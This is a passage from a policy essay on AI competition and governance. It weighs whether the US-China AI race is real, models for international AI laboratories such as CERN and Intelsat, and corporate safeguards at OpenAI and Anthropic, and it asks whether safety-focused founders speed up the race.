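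*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that a race needs a finish line and that AI doesn't have one. A new weapon gives a country an advantage only until others copy it, and AI methods spread especially fast. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Faster American development can therefore speed up Chinese development as well. Believing there is a race can also start one, if each country treats the other's spending as a sign of hostile intent.

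In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. China's 2025 "AI Plus" plan concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, while the United States tends to define the competition as a race to AGI, as the Council on Foreign Relations observes. But some Chinese companies, like the American ones, are aiming for AGI. DeepSeek's founder, for instance, has said that he wants to build it.

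A stronger reply is that even a brief lead could be decisive. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, that may depend on whether AI will become more important than nuclear weapons, and on whether the rivalry resembles the Second World War or the Cold War. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to keep a lead from lasting, even if AI systems start to improve themselves. But in the intelligence explosion that Shulman and Armstrong feared, a country would need to keep its lead only long enough to disarm its rival.

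Arbel and Tokson also accept that a few technologies spread slowly because they require huge factories and great practical skill, including the machines that print the most advanced chips. Frontier training depends on those chips, so AI may spread more slowly than its software. So far, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders, which supports Arbel and Tokson's argument. If the gap began to widen as AI took over more of the research, the case for treating the competition as a race would be much stronger.

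### A laboratory shared between countries

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to do particle physics that none of them could easily afford alone. Members pay according to their national income, and each has one vote. The founding treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. An AI laboratory run this way would be much more open than a classified national project, and its members could vote to stop its work.

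Such a laboratory would cost far more than CERN, whose annual budget of roughly $1.5 billion is what Anthropic spends on computing in about two weeks. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of construction costs, matching the computing capacity that OpenAI had in 2025 would cost about $72 billion, or 48 years of CERN's budget, excluding electricity and staff. Governments could afford this if they thought it important enough, since the International Space Station cost more than $100 billion. They would still have to compete with companies for chips or make companies hand over some of theirs. That would be difficult without the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity.

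Recruiting would be hard too. CERN employs fewer than 3,000 people and relies on more than 10,000 visiting scientists, paid by their own universities, for much of its research. They come because no other laboratory has such a powerful accelerator. AI researchers can find more computing power at a company, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few of them more than $100 million each. A public laboratory might attract people who want to publish or who distrust the companies, but it probably couldn't hire most of the leading researchers unless it took over their employers.

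The effect of a different kind of laboratory on safety depends largely on what happens to the companies already developing advanced AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium whose member countries would ban advanced AI development everywhere else. The ban would end the race if every important country joined and could detect cheating, but it would be much harder to achieve than setting up the laboratory.

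In 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories" containing about 100,000 advanced chips each. It compared the plan to a CERN for AI, but it wants the sites to help European companies and scientists train their own very large models. If the plan succeeds, more developers will be competing to build advanced AI. A shared laboratory could avoid adding to the competition by studying safety and testing other developers' models without trying to surpass them. But companies would have to give it access to their best models, and they already limit what their own evaluators can see.

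Intelsat, the international satellite company, is another model. Researchers at Forethought have discussed how an AGI project could similarly treat AGI as commercial infrastructure. The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964, and each country's shares and votes came to depend on how much it used the satellites. The United States began with 61 per cent and lost its majority as others used the system more. Other countries accepted American dominance at first in return for access. The Soviet Union stayed out and later created a rival network.

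An AGI coalition could begin in much the same way, but it wouldn't end the race with China. A majority share would also matter far more than it did for satellites. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project would become a de facto world government after a large enough intelligence explosion. In that case, voting rules would protect the smaller members only if the host country couldn't seize the data centres.

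### Companies that limit their own investors

Under Delaware law, which applies to most large American companies, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its stated purpose against shareholders' profits and the interests of people the company affects. They can therefore accept lower profits for safety, but outsiders can't make them do so. Only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over the balance, and they are the most likely to want higher profits. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024, a year after it began as a public benefit corporation.

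Nonprofit control is formally stronger, but it may not hold in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. The investors had no vote. But nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

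A law firm that OpenAI hired concluded that concerns about safety or the pace of development hadn't caused the board to dismiss the chief executive, so the dismissal wasn't a clear test of safety against profit. Even so, a board's power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the staff can follow him to a richer competitor.

Since OpenAI changed its legal form in 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors would set aside shareholders' financial interests when making decisions about safety. But the Foundation owned about a quarter of the company after the change, so it too gains from growth. The committee may have influenced the pauses of 2026, though OpenAI presented them as the company's own decisions.

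Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic would choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees can't order Anthropic to stop training a model. They would have to choose directors willing to give that order or to replace the chief executive. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

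The trust has appointed directors, but it has not forced Anthropic to give up revenue in any publicly known case. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, even though its earlier policy required the board to consult the trust before making changes. The trustees either accepted the decision or couldn't prevent it. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms and delayed its next model, both of which could cost it money, but Amodei announced those decisions and outsiders can't tell whether the trust affected them. He may be more careful because he knows that trustees could one day replace his board, but the public would be unable to see that influence.

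### Whether careful people should build frontier AI

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They have defended this by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-minded developers among the leaders than to leave the lead to others. A careful laboratory might win the race, and it can also study the most capable models and influence competitors by example. OpenAI and Google published frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities within eight months of Anthropic's first scaling policy.

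But a new laboratory can also make its rivals hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers because nobody knows the real ones, that without the newcomer the first AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. The newcomer has a 25 per cent chance of building it first, and its AI would have an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If its arrival changed nothing else, the overall chance of safety would rise to 65 per cent. But if its rivals cut corners in response, and the chance that their AI is safe fell below about 53 per cent, the newcomer would have made the world less safe. If competition also lowered the newcomer's own chance of safety to 70 per cent, that threshold would rise to about 57 per cent.

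The strongest objection to starting a safer laboratory is that almost every founder can say theirs will be safer. DeepMind's founders were worried about dangerous AI when they started the company in 2010. Elon Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI five years later, partly because they didn't want Google to lead alone. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, Musk started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. All of them said they wanted to make AI safe or beneficial, and the result was five laboratories instead of one. The departure of Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI with fewer of the people most worried about safety.

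Some of this competition would have happened anyway. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers had the money and their own reasons to build large models, and ChatGPT came out before Claude, so it is hard to blame Anthropic for starting the commercial race. But Anthropic speeds the race up by staying in the lead, as Amodei concedes, so its influence on other companies has to make up for the added speed. The case for joining an existing laboratory's safety team is stronger than the case for founding a new laboratory, because joining doesn't add a competitor.

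A careful newcomer could reduce the harm by agreeing in advance to leave the race. OpenAI promised something like this in its 2018 charter, which says it would "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it has never publicly invoked the promise.
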